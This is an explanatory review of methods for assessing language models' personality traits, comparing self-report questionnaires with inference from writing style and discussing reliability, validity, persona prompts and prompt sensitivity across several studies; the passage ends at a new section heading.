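# Inferring the personality traits of language models from their writing style instead of questionnaires

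## Personality traits and the kinds of evidence for them

People who use several large language models often say that the models have different personalities, and that one seems chatty and another blunt. Researchers measure such differences in two main ways. Some give a model a personality questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people, and score its answers. Others infer traits from the model's writing style, meaning its word choice, tone, certainty and manner of arguing.

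Questionnaires and writing style can suggest different personality traits for the same model. A model might score as highly agreeable on a questionnaire by rating statements such as "Sympathize with others' feelings" as very accurate descriptions of itself. When a company uses it to fix software, the same model might write messages like "Wrong file. Reverted." and never include a thank-you. Evidence from real models gives little reason to expect the two methods to agree. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, scored how far models write as if working alongside the reader, with words such as "we", "please" and "thanks", and compared this with the models' agreeableness scores on a questionnaire. The correlation was −0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a value near zero means that one score is little help in predicting the other. This correlation was small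 enough to be due to chance (p = 0.11), so it is better evidence of no clear relation than of a reversed one.

The score that should count as the model's agreeableness depends on what a trait is and what each kind of evidence is likely to miss.

### Traits and the Big Five

A trait is a lasting tendency that recurs across situations and distinguishes one individual from others. A bad mood after a bad morning is therefore a state, not a trait. A habit that everybody shares is not a trait either. If all models write tersely when they fix software, their terseness is evidence about the task rather than about any one model.

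A trait has to distinguish one individual from another, so a trait score is usually relative to a comparison group. Zhao and colleagues standardised their scores across 80 models, so a score of 1 on one of their scales means one standard deviation above the average of those models. The score can't be used to compare the model with people.

The most common description of human personality uses five broad dimensions, called the Big Five. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of questionnaire statements. Its 50-item Big Five questionnaire has ten statements for each dimension, and one statement per dimension appears below.

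| Dimension | What a high scorer is like | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Imaginative, interested in ideas | "Have a vivid imagination" |
| Conscientiousness | Orderly, dependable | "Am always prepared" |
| Extraversion | Sociable, energetic | "Am the life of the party" |
| Agreeableness | Considerate, cooperative | "Sympathize with others' feelings" |
| Neuroticism | Easily worried or upset | "Get stressed out easily" |

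Respondents rate each statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Some statements are scored in reverse, so a rating of 1 on "Insult people" adds 5 points to agreeableness. The instructions ask people to describe themselves in relation to others of their own sex and roughly their own age, a comparison that a language model has no obvious way to make.

The names of the dimensions and the direction of scoring vary between questionnaires. The IPIP version scores neuroticism in reverse, as Emotional Stability, and uses the name Intellect/Imagination for openness. Oliver John and Christopher Soto's questionnaire, which appears on Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* page, uses the names Negative Emotionality and Open-Mindedness, respectively. A reader comparing two studies has to check that a high score means the same thing in both.

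### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe a trait directly, so psychologists work from clues. In *Personality Data*, a chapter of the textbook *The Personality Puzzle*, the psychologist David Funder sorts these clues into self-reports, informants' reports, life outcomes and behaviour.

Self-reports are cheap to collect, and by one count that Funder cites, 70 percent of the articles in an important personality journal relied on them. People are also well placed to describe themselves. They are present in every situation of their own lives, they know hopes and fears that others cannot see, and a few attributes, such as self-esteem, consist of what people believe about themselves. But people flatter themselves or hold things back, and they can overlook their most constant traits, so someone who is always grouchy may not notice it.

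Acquaintances may notice traits that people miss in themselves. In his research, Funder asks students to name the two people on campus who know them best, then averages those two people's judgments. Informants are sometimes more accurate than the person concerned about very desirable or very undesirable traits, and a quality like charm depends entirely on how other people see the person. But informants have no access to private experience, and most see the person in only one setting, such as the office or home. They also remember dramatic incidents better than the everyday behavior that reveals more about personality. Participants who choose their own informants may choose people who admire them.

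Life outcomes are verifiable facts such as grades, marriages and dismissals from jobs. In one study that Funder describes, observers rated students' bedrooms. Tidy rooms tended to belong to conscientious students and rooms with varied books to students high in openness, while extraverts' and introverts' rooms looked much alike. Life outcomes are hard to interpret because they have many causes. For example, a conscientious person can lose a job because of a recession.

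The remaining kind of evidence is behaviour itself. Researchers have had people carry a recorder that captured 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, and have let smoke seep under a laboratory door to see how long a participant would sit there. With such data, psychologists don't have to take anyone's word, but the data are expensive to collect and ambiguous. Someone might make long telephone calls because they are extraverted or because of a family crisis. Funder even calls behavioural data uninterpretable on their own, since researchers know that phone records carry information about personality only because they have checked those records against reports from the owners and their acquaintances.

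A language model's writing can fall under more than one of these headings, depending on how a researcher scores it. If a program counts words, the result is behavioural data. The usual program is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which reports the share of a text's words that fall in set categories, such as polite words or negations. If a person or a second language model (a judge model) reads the same text and rates its author's agreeableness, the result is an observer rating and is subject to observers' biases. A rating based on one conversation may also lack the main strength of observer ratings, which is long acquaintance with the target, such as the months Funder's informants have spent watching theirs.

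Behavioural data are also scarce for people but plentiful for language models. Agents leave complete records of their work, and Zhao and colleagues could begin with 345,667 of them, though such data are as ambiguous for models as for people. Life outcomes have no close counterpart in models. A model's success rate on tasks might serve, but it must depend heavily on ability. A model's answer when asked what it would do if a user insulted it is not a record of behaviour. Funder treats such answers from people as a hybrid of self-report and behaviour, and warns that people may not do what they expect to do.

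### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements give the same result, and a measurement has to be reliable before it can be right. W. W. Norton's *Quality of Data*, the next chapter of Funder's textbook, illustrates this with a school exercise in which pupils measured the distance to another school by laying a metre stick end over end. Individual measurements ranged from about 750 to over 1,200 metres. Random errors largely cancelled out in the averages of three classes, which were 957, 959 and 956 metres, each based on 35 measurements.

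Questionnaires have many items for the same reason. If a scale has *n* items and the average correlation between them is *p*, a standard estimate of its reliability (Cronbach's alpha) is *np* / (1 + *p*(*n* − 1)). Five items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.68, and ten give 0.81. Similarly, a researcher who scores writing style can get a more reliable score by reading more samples.

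Averaging does not remove an error that every measurement shares. If all the metre sticks had been too short, the three classes would have agreed just as closely on a wrong distance. Their measurements would have been reliable but not valid, because validity is whether a score reflects what it is supposed to reflect. Nobody can look up a person's true agreeableness, so psychologists assess validity by comparing measures with one another.

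Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same trait. Discriminant validity is the lack of agreement between measures of different traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a researcher needs both, and therefore has to measure more than one trait by more than one method. They put all the resulting correlations in a single table. Here is a small example with invented numbers for agreeableness and extraversion, in which a group of models has answered a questionnaire and a judge model has rated samples of their text.

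| | Agreeableness, questionnaire | Extraversion, questionnaire | Agreeableness, text rating | Extraversion, text rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
| Extraversion, questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.88) | | |
| Agreeableness, text rating | 0.30 | 0.12 | (0.85) | |
| Extraversion, text rating | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | (0.86) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and all are high. The two methods correlate at 0.30 for agreeableness and 0.35 for extraversion, which is some evidence of convergence. Both values also exceed the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method, which are 0.12 and 0.15. Campbell and Fiske thought this requirement almost too obvious to state, but they found that published tests often failed to meet it.

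The invented scores fail a harder requirement, which is that agreeableness on the questionnaire should correlate more strongly with agreeableness in the text than with extraversion on the same questionnaire. The first correlation is 0.30 and the second is 0.60. Something about answering the questionnaire pushes both of its scores up or down together, perhaps a habit of choosing whichever answer sounds best. Campbell and Fiske called this method variance and held that every test score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Their last requirement, that the traits correlate in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three traits, so it cannot be applied to this table.

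Human data often look worse than the invented figures. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test. In another study, officers and their subordinates both rated the officers' leadership. Only one of 11 variables had a correlation between the two sources that was higher than the correlations between different variables, and that correlation was 0.29. So a weak match between a model's questionnaire answers and its text would not by itself distinguish models from people, or show which of the two scores, if either, measures the trait.

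Criterion validity is how well a score relates to an outcome outside the test. For the agreeable but curt model, the outcome might be whether it stays civil with a rude customer, or whether it gives in when a user insists on a mistake. A score could predict one of these and not the other. If a score predicts something useful but doesn't correlate with any other measure of agreeableness, it would be worth keeping under a different name.

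### The model, the persona and the agent

All of this assumes that researchers know whose trait they are measuring. That is rarely in doubt with a person, but a language model's trait could belong to at least three things. The trained model is the set of numerical weights that training produces. A persona is a character that someone tells or trains the model to play. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for instance by running commands, within software called a harness that supplies its instructions, tools and memory.

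*Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a review of the early research, separates attempts to measure a model's "intrinsic" personality from attempts to make it exhibit a chosen one. Some of the latter change the model's weights by retraining it, while others only describe the desired character in the prompt. If the same weights can produce a gentle nurse under one prompt and a sour critic under another, an agreeableness score taken from either describes the character rather than the weights. Leaving the character out of the prompt does not fully solve the problem, because developers usually train a chat model to answer as a helpful assistant, which is also a persona. Wen and colleagues noted that the search for an intrinsic personality presupposes that models acquired one in their initial training and that tests for humans can measure it. They considered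 the second assumption questionable.

The harness adds another layer. One harness may demand brief status notes while another encourages the model to explain itself, and a curt style could come from either the instructions or the weights. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two statistically. For each feature of behaviour or wording, they treated the value in a given run as a sum:

value = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

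Zhao and colleagues estimated the task and harness effects, subtracted them, and built their trait scores from what was left. This is a reasonable way to isolate the model's own style, and it works best when many models have run in the same harnesses. But it assumes that a given harness shifts every model by the same amount. An instruction to be brief might make one model write much less and barely affect another, and subtracting a common amount would not remove that difference. They do not report how large the subtracted effects were, so it is hard to judge how much of a raw style score comes from the task and harness.

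Their published scores hint that the correction does not remove all the effects of context. Claude Opus 4.5 appears to be listed twice, once under its general name and once under a dated one. On five of the six scales, the two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the sixth, which reflects negations and all-or-none words such as "never" and "always", one entry scores 2.38 and the other −0.66. That scale was also the least stable of the six when the researchers left out one type of task at a time, so the gap may reflect the scale's instability more than anything about the model. Still, if both entries refer to the same weights, something other than the weights must explain the difference of three standard deviations.

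It is also risky to attribute a trait to a product name, because versions with the same name can differ. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.33 on the scale for writing as if alongside the reader, and the October 2024 version scored 1.67. Both scores are far above average, but the first was a poor guide to the second.

The agreeable questionnaire answers and the curt messages may both be accurate. The answers came from an assistant persona in a chat window, and the messages came from an agent in a software harness that may have prompted it for short notes. A researcher could test this by giving the model the questionnaire inside the harness and collecting samples of its ordinary prose from the chat window. If the model rated itself less agreeable in the harness, or wrote more warmly in the chat window, the difference in settings would explain at least part of the original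 conflict. If neither changed, the two methods would be giving conflicting results about the same thing.

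## What people's writing reveals about their personality

Psychologists tried inferring personality traits from people's writing before researchers applied the approach to language models. The inferences are easier to check for people, because they can fill in a questionnaire and others can describe them. Word use is weakly related to how writers describe themselves and more strongly related to how observers describe them.

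### Word use and self-reports

Much of this research uses one collection of student essays. Pennebaker and King (1999) asked psychology students to write whatever came into their minds for 20 minutes, gave them a Big Five questionnaire, and counted their words by category with a program called LIWC. The correlations they found were small. In *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality*, Mairesse, Walker and colleagues (2007) recalculated them on 2,479 essays, including some from later years. Students who used more words like "I" and "me" described themselves as less emotionally stable (r = −0.15), as did those who used more words for negative emotions (−0.18). Students who swore more rated themselves as less agreeable (−0.14). Those who wrote more about school rated themselves as less open (−0.20), and no word category correlated more strongly with any trait.

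Mairesse and colleagues then combined 102 features of each essay in statistical models and tested the models on new essays. The predictions correlated with self-reports at 0.33 for openness and 0.24 for emotional stability. For the other three traits, the models were not significantly better than guessing that everyone is average. Social media posts seem to work a little better. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) cites a model that Park and colleagues trained on Facebook posts. Its scores correlated with self-reports at 0.26 to 0.41, with an average of 0.37.

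*The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) is the largest summary of the LIWC research, a meta-analysis of 31 samples with 85,724 people. For each trait, the strongest correlation between a word category and self-reports was between 0.08 and 0.14. All 52 categories together explained an average of 5.1% of the variance in self-reported traits, equivalent to a single correlation of about 0.23. These figures are corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires. Without that correction, the 5.1% falls to 3.8%.

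Even that small percentage comes more from content than from style. In their supplementary tables, Koutsoumpis and colleagues separate function words, such as pronouns and articles, from content words, such as those about work or emotions. Function words are closer to style in the strict sense because they reveal little about the topic. Function words explained 1.3% of the variance in self-reports, and content words explained 3.7%.

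The correlations also depend on the kind of text. Self-reported extraversion correlated with word count at 0.23 in speech but only 0.03 in writing. Anger words correlated with conscientiousness at −0.15 in informal language but only −0.05 in other language. As a joke, Koutsoumpis and colleagues ran LIWC on their own manuscript. A third of its words had more than six letters, which would suggest that its authors are high in openness, but journal articles tend to use long words whoever writes them. *A Failed Cross-Validation Study* (Martínez-Huertas, Moreno and colleagues, 2022) reports that links between LIWC categories and personality did not hold up in an attempt to confirm them, and presents this as an example of how poorly exploratory findings generalise.

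### Word use and observers' ratings

Mairesse and colleagues also analysed recordings of 96 people who had carried a recorder in their daily lives, with about 130 clips per person. The speakers rated their own personality traits, and observers who didn't know them rated those traits after listening to the clips. Both columns below therefore cover the same speakers and words, and differ only in who rated the traits.

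| Feature of speech and trait | Correlation with self-reports | Correlation with observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words and extraversion | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Swearing and agreeableness | −0.28 | −0.51 |
| Swearing and conscientiousness | −0.29 | −0.61 |
| "I" and similar words, and emotional stability | −0.16 | −0.41 |
| Words for anger and extraversion | −0.02 | 0.37 |

The meta-analysis also found that word use was more closely related to observers' ratings of personality than to self-reports. Word categories together explained 38.5% of the variance in observers' ratings, compared with 5.1% for self-reports, and the strongest correlations with observers' ratings were between 0.18 and 0.39 in absolute value. The observer figures are much less certain, because they come from only five samples with 1,637 people. For example, the correlation between swearing and agreeableness was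 −0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to −0.07.

Observers formed their impressions from the same speech that the researchers analysed, so a correlation between their ratings and word use does not establish that writing reveals a "real" personality that observers see and authors misreport. If listeners think that careless people swear, they will rate anyone who swears as low in conscientiousness, and the correlation will be high whether or not they are right. The last row of the table looks like a case of this. Observers took angry words as a sign of extraversion, but the speakers' own ratings did not support this.

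Observers are partly right about personality. For 20 of the 260 possible pairs of a trait and a word category, use of the words correlated significantly with both self-reports and observers' ratings of the trait. For example, people who swore more were less agreeable and less conscientious by both measures. But overall agreement between self-reports and observers' ratings was modest in the two studies where Koutsoumpis and colleagues could check it. In the study of 96 speakers, each rated by six observers, agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 depending on the trait. In a study of 942 people, each rated by one observer, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.13.

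A judge model could agree closely with human readers just because it shares their assumptions about how agreeable people write.

### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation of 0.3 can be statistically significant and still help little in judging an individual. Suppose that scores on a ten-item agreeableness questionnaire can range from 10 to 50 and follow a bell curve with an average of 35 and a standard deviation of 6. A researcher who knows nothing about a person should guess 35, and can be 95% confident that the person's score is between 23 and 47.

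The researcher then runs a text tool on Maria's emails, and she scores one standard deviation above average. If the tool's scores have a correlation of *r* with questionnaire scores, the best guess for her questionnaire score becomes 35 + 6*r*, and the error in that guess has a standard deviation of 6√(1 − *r*²).

| Correlation | Variance explained | Best guess for Maria | 95% range | People the tool places in the correct half |
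|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 35.6 | 24 to 47 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 36.8 | 26 to 48 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 38.0 | 28 to 48 | 67% |

The last column is the share of all people whom the tool would correctly place above or below average, calculated as 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. Random guessing would get 50% right. Real results come close to the formula's values. When Mairesse and colleagues divided the essay writers into a high and a low half on each trait, their best models placed 57% of them correctly for emotional stability and 62% for openness. Their predictions of these traits had correlations of 0.24 and 0.33, respectively.

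Even with a correlation of 0.5, Maria could easily be less agreeable than average. Correlations of this size are more useful for comparing the averages of large groups. But someone who wants to know whether a particular language model is agreeable has the same problem as the researcher with Maria's emails.

### Language models as readers of human text

Language models can rate an author's personality without any examples to learn from, which researchers call zero-shot scoring. Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait. The correlation between these ratings and the users' self-reports averaged 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, compared with 0.37 for a model that Park and colleagues had trained for the task.

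For 68 of the users, Peters and Matz also had ratings from Facebook friends. The friends' ratings correlated with self-reports at an average of 0.30, and with the two models' ratings at 0.27 and 0.28. Peters and Matz concluded that the models were about as accurate as human observers. This is plausible, but 68 people are too few to establish it. In a sample that small, a correlation of 0.27 is compatible with a true value from about 0.03 to 0.48. The friends' questionnaire also had only ten items for all five traits, so it was probably unreliable.

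Some of the models' errors were systematic. On the questionnaire, women scored slightly higher than men in agreeableness and clearly higher in neuroticism. The models rated women much higher in agreeableness, and also higher in openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, but found no difference in neuroticism. They may have mistaken a writing style common among women on Facebook for a set of personality traits.

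*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. Seven commercial models scored people's spontaneous streams of thought in one sample and daily video diaries in another. The models' scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as other people's ratings usually do. The average of all seven models' scores agreed best, as expected if each model makes some random errors of its own. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which is better evidence than agreement with a questionnaire alone.

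Other studies found much less accurate scoring. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, gave four models transcripts of interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. None of the models' ratings correlated with self-reports above 0.27. The ratings were consistent even though they were inaccurate. When GPT-4.1-Mini scored 50 people's transcripts three times, its conscientiousness ratings had a reliability of 1.00, but for the full sample they correlated with self-reports at only 0.25. The study may understate what the models could do, because Zhu and colleagues removed punctuation and common function words before scoring, which discarded much of the style, and used a questionnaire with only two items per trait.

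In *PsyTEx*, Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o, to judge from the student essays whether each writer was high or low on each trait. Average accuracy ranged from 52% to 57%. GPT-4o did best, but only matched the average of the word-count models that Mairesse and colleagues had trained on these essays 18 years earlier. Newer language models may do better, but the matching averages suggest that the essays contain little information about how their writers fill in questionnaires.

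Bhandarkar and colleagues also had each model mark the passages that revealed a trait, then deleted those passages and had the model judge the writers again. GPT-4o then called far fewer writers "high", but its average accuracy stayed at 57%, so the marked passages had influenced its answers without making them more accurate. Across the models, changing details such as the prompt's wording reversed about 20–40% of the decisions.

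The kind of text probably explains part of the difference between these results. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with a chatbot and then answer a 50-item questionnaire. A second model scored the conversations, and its scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58. But one of the chatbot's questions, whether the person would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day, is nearly a questionnaire item about extraversion. A model can score the answer without using its style. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology*, cite correlations of up to 0.44 for personality interviews by GPT-4 and conclude that language models can't yet replace validated tests where the stakes are high.

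Training the scoring model also helps. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that, in a large sample of answers to open-ended questions, agreement with self-reports rose as researchers customised the model more, and zero-shot models did worst. For text that people wrote for other purposes, it seems reasonable to expect a correlation of about 0.3 with self-reports.

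### Why text tools are not independent of questionnaires

Nearly all of these studies treat self-report questionnaire scores as the correct answer, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use writing style as an alternative to questionnaires.

Researchers usually build a tool for inferring personality from text by collecting writing from people who have also completed a questionnaire. They fit a statistical model to estimate the questionnaire scores from features of the writing, then test it on other people who have completed the same questionnaire. A high agreeableness score from this tool means that people who write this way tend to rate themselves as agreeable. When applied to a language model's text, the tool estimates how a person who wrote like that would fill in the questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske's test requires a comparison of two separate methods, so comparing this estimate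 with the language model's own questionnaire answers does not meet it.

Boyd and Pennebaker, in *Language-based Personality*, object to training tools to predict self-reports, even for use on people. They argue that self-reports record people's theories about themselves, so a tool trained this way is limited to those theories and takes on their flaws. Such a tool can never score as more accurate than the questionnaire, because any disagreement between the two counts as the tool's error.

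Some tools depend on questionnaires less directly than others. LIWC counts words without using questionnaire data, but the claim that frequent use of "I" indicates neuroticism relies on such data. Mairesse and colleagues trained some models on observers' ratings instead of self-reports, but the observers had rated the speakers on statements from a Big Five questionnaire. A zero-shot judge model has not been trained on matched essays and scores for the task, but its training data probably includes a lot of text about the Big Five, including the questionnaires themselves. Researchers also validate its ratings by comparing them with self-reports, which Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge is "inherently circular".

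Text tools can learn from questionnaires and still produce scores that mostly reflect something else, since word categories explain only 5% of the variance in self-reports. This makes it hard to interpret disagreements between a tool and a questionnaire. If a tool rates a language model as disagreeable but the model's questionnaire answers score as agreeable, the tool's ordinary error could account for the whole difference. Researchers also calibrated these tools on human authors, so even their modest accuracy with people may not carry over to machine-written text.

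Boyd and Pennebaker propose measuring narrower habits of language and checking them against outcomes rather than questionnaires. They cite research in which such measures predicted college grades and resilience to trauma, and say these measures often predict specific behaviour better than self-reports do. Researchers could do the same with language models, for instance by testing whether models that use more words expressing certainty are less likely to correct their mistakes. If they are, counting those words would help predict which models correct their mistakes, whatever the models score on questionnaires.

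## The case for giving language models personality questionnaires

Researchers interpret the results of text-based personality tools largely by reference to questionnaires, so many give language models the questionnaires directly. Every model then answers the same questions, whereas writing samples differ in topic and task. Researchers can also compare the scores with decades of human results and use standard statistics to check whether the answers are consistent enough to interpret.

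Giving language models personality questionnaires is still common. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports how 22 recent models answered 11 psychological questionnaires. According to a review, *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, the most robust finding of this research is that models give reproducible answers that differ from one model to another.

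Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues make the most thorough case for the method in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They start from the lexical hypothesis, which holds that people have words for the personality differences that matter most to them. A model that learns from large amounts of human text should therefore learn how those differences show up in language. Their case requires questionnaire scores to be consistent, to agree with other measures and to predict how the model writes. It doesn't require the model to have feelings or to know itself, because they define its "synthetic" personality as traits that people may perceive in its output. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge,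 Serapio-García also argues that making rules about AI systems is pointless without knowing what one is measuring.

### How Serapio-García and colleagues gave the questionnaires

They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, including GPT-4o. Each model answered two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). It also rated 75 statements from questionnaires on related subjects, such as aggression and creativity.

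Reliability statistics need many respondents, and a model is only one, so the researchers simulated 1,250 respondents by varying the prompt. Each version combined one of 50 short biographies, one of five introductory phrases and one of five explanations of the rating scale. In one version, the model had to rate the statement "I value cooperation over competition" from 1 to 5 as someone who loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. The researchers used the same 1,250 combinations for every questionnaire, so they could check whether a simulated respondent who scored as extraverted on one also did so on another.

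The researchers presented each statement in a fresh prompt, without the model's earlier answers. For the PaLM models, they looked up the probability of each option as the next piece of text and recorded the most probable one, rather than asking for a written answer. Where they lacked this access to a model, they used software that restricted its output to the permitted options. Either way, the recorded answer could not be a refusal or a claim to have no personality.

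All 1,250 respondents are characters described in prompts, and some of the biographies nearly state a trait. One includes "I'm usually very shy" and another "People notice how organized I am". The statistics therefore measure how consistently a model answers as a character, and are weaker evidence of what the model is like without one.

### Reliability and agreement between questionnaires

The results depended mostly on the model's training. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions. The table shows the range of Cronbach's alpha across the five IPIP-NEO scales and the average correlations between the IPIP-NEO and the BFI.

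| Model | Training | Reliability (alpha) | Same trait, two questionnaires | Different traits, two questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
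| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Base models of all sizes failed every test. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones usually did better. The average correlation between the two questionnaires rose from 0.69 for the smallest Flan-PaLM model to 0.90 for the largest.

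Part of the high reliability comes from the length of the questionnaire. Each IPIP-NEO scale has 60 items, and 60 items with an average correlation of only 0.15 would give an alpha of 0.91. GPT-4o's alpha of 0.97 still implies an average correlation of about 0.35, well above the near-zero correlation that random answers would produce.

For discriminant validity, the researchers required correlations for the same trait to exceed those for different traits by an average of at least 0.40. GPT-4o met this threshold, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo's two agreeableness scores matched well, but characters that scored high on agreeableness also tended to score high on other desirable traits. The IPIP-NEO and the BFI are both questionnaires with five-point scales, so all of these correlations could be raised by what Campbell and Fiske called method variance.

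The same problem applies to what Serapio-García and colleagues call criterion validity. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with how much its characters valued achievement and at 0.73 with how much they valued conformity, in line with research on people. But these values were also measured by questionnaire, so the correlations don't link the scores to anything outside the test. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have done little to check models' personalities against their behaviour.

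Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models answer more reliably than base models because whatever helps a model follow instructions also helps it emulate a personality. But answering on a five-point scale as an assigned persona, such as someone who loves ravioli, also requires following instructions. A base model could therefore answer unreliably because it can't do the task, and its low reliability wouldn't then be evidence about its writing style.

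### The test on social media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that they had checked questionnaires against other questionnaires, so they also tested whether the scores would predict how models write.

They first wrote prompts for characters at nine levels of each trait. At the lowest level of extraversion, the character was "extremely introverted", "extremely silent" and so on, and at the highest it was "extremely extraverted" and "extremely talkative". Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts. The largest model in each of four families answered the IPIP-NEO under every prompt. It also wrote up to 1.125 million social media posts under the same prompts. Apply Magic Sauce, a program that predicts personality from text, then scored the posts.

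The questionnaire scores and the text scores had an average correlation of 0.67 across the four models (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o). All four models exceeded the average of 0.38 that the researchers cite for the correlation between people's questionnaire scores and their language. The posts also followed the trait levels requested in the prompts. The rank correlation between requested level and text score ranged from 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM, to 0.89, for agreeableness in GPT-4o. Common words in Flan-PaLM's posts included "happy" and "relaxing" when it was prompted for extremely low neuroticism, and "hate" and "stressed" when it was prompted for extremely high neuroticism.

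This is good evidence that a questionnaire can detect a character that a model has been told to play, and that the character carries over into a different task. That's useful for a developer who wants to check that a persona prompt works. But the comparison with people is misleading, because nobody told the human participants to be extremely anxious or kind.

The adjectives in the prompts could produce most of the correlation between questionnaire scores and text scores, even if the model's answers and writing had no other link. If two scores are related only because both follow the same instruction, their correlation should be roughly the product of their correlations with that instruction. For Flan-PaLM 540B, the requested level correlated with questionnaire scores at an average of 0.96 and with text scores at 0.68, which gives a product of 0.65. For Llama 2-Chat 70B, the correlations were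 0.95 and 0.78, which gives 0.74. Both products are close to the reported average of 0.67. The comparison is approximate because the 0.67 covers all 2,250 prompts, while the other correlations cover the 450 that targeted each trait.

A buyer who wants to know which of two models writes more agreeably needs a comparison of models that nobody has told to play a character. In a study of such models by Zhao and colleagues, agreeableness scores were not clearly related to collegial wording.

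### Wording, order and unstable scores

Critics object that small changes to the test can change the scores. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave questionnaires to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models with three prompts that meant the same thing. Scores usually differed significantly between prompts, and they also changed with the order of the answer options.

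The high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues report partly answers this objection. The models' answers remained consistent across five introductory phrases and five explanations of the scale. But those explanations differ only slightly, for example between "rate how much you agree" and "rate your level of agreement", and all of them list the options from lowest to highest, so the results do not address option order. Researchers could give each item in both orders and average the answers, which would cancel out a simple preference for the last option. If the two orders gave very different scores, though, the average might not describe the model's answers in either.

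*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025) tested 25 open models, with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, using 250 question orders and 100 paraphrase settings. It also varied the persona, the conversation history and whether the model reasoned before answering, and collected over 2 million measurements. Changing the order of the questions could shift the scores considerably. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales.

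Asking each question in a separate prompt removes the effect of question order, because the model never sees the other questions. The answers can still change when a question is paraphrased, but researchers can reduce this effect by averaging over many paraphrases. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging over 100 versions would give a standard error of 0.03.

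Whether 0.3 is large depends on what it is compared with. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives average BFI scores for three models over 20 runs, alongside figures for humans.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
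| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

All three models score about one point below the human average for neuroticism, so an error of 0.3 would not hide the difference. Their agreeableness scores differ by only 0.03, so with the same error, a single version of the test could not rank them. Averaging over several versions would give a more precise ranking, but a user talks to a model under one particular prompt, and the average may not predict well how the model behaves under that prompt.

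### Socially desirable answers

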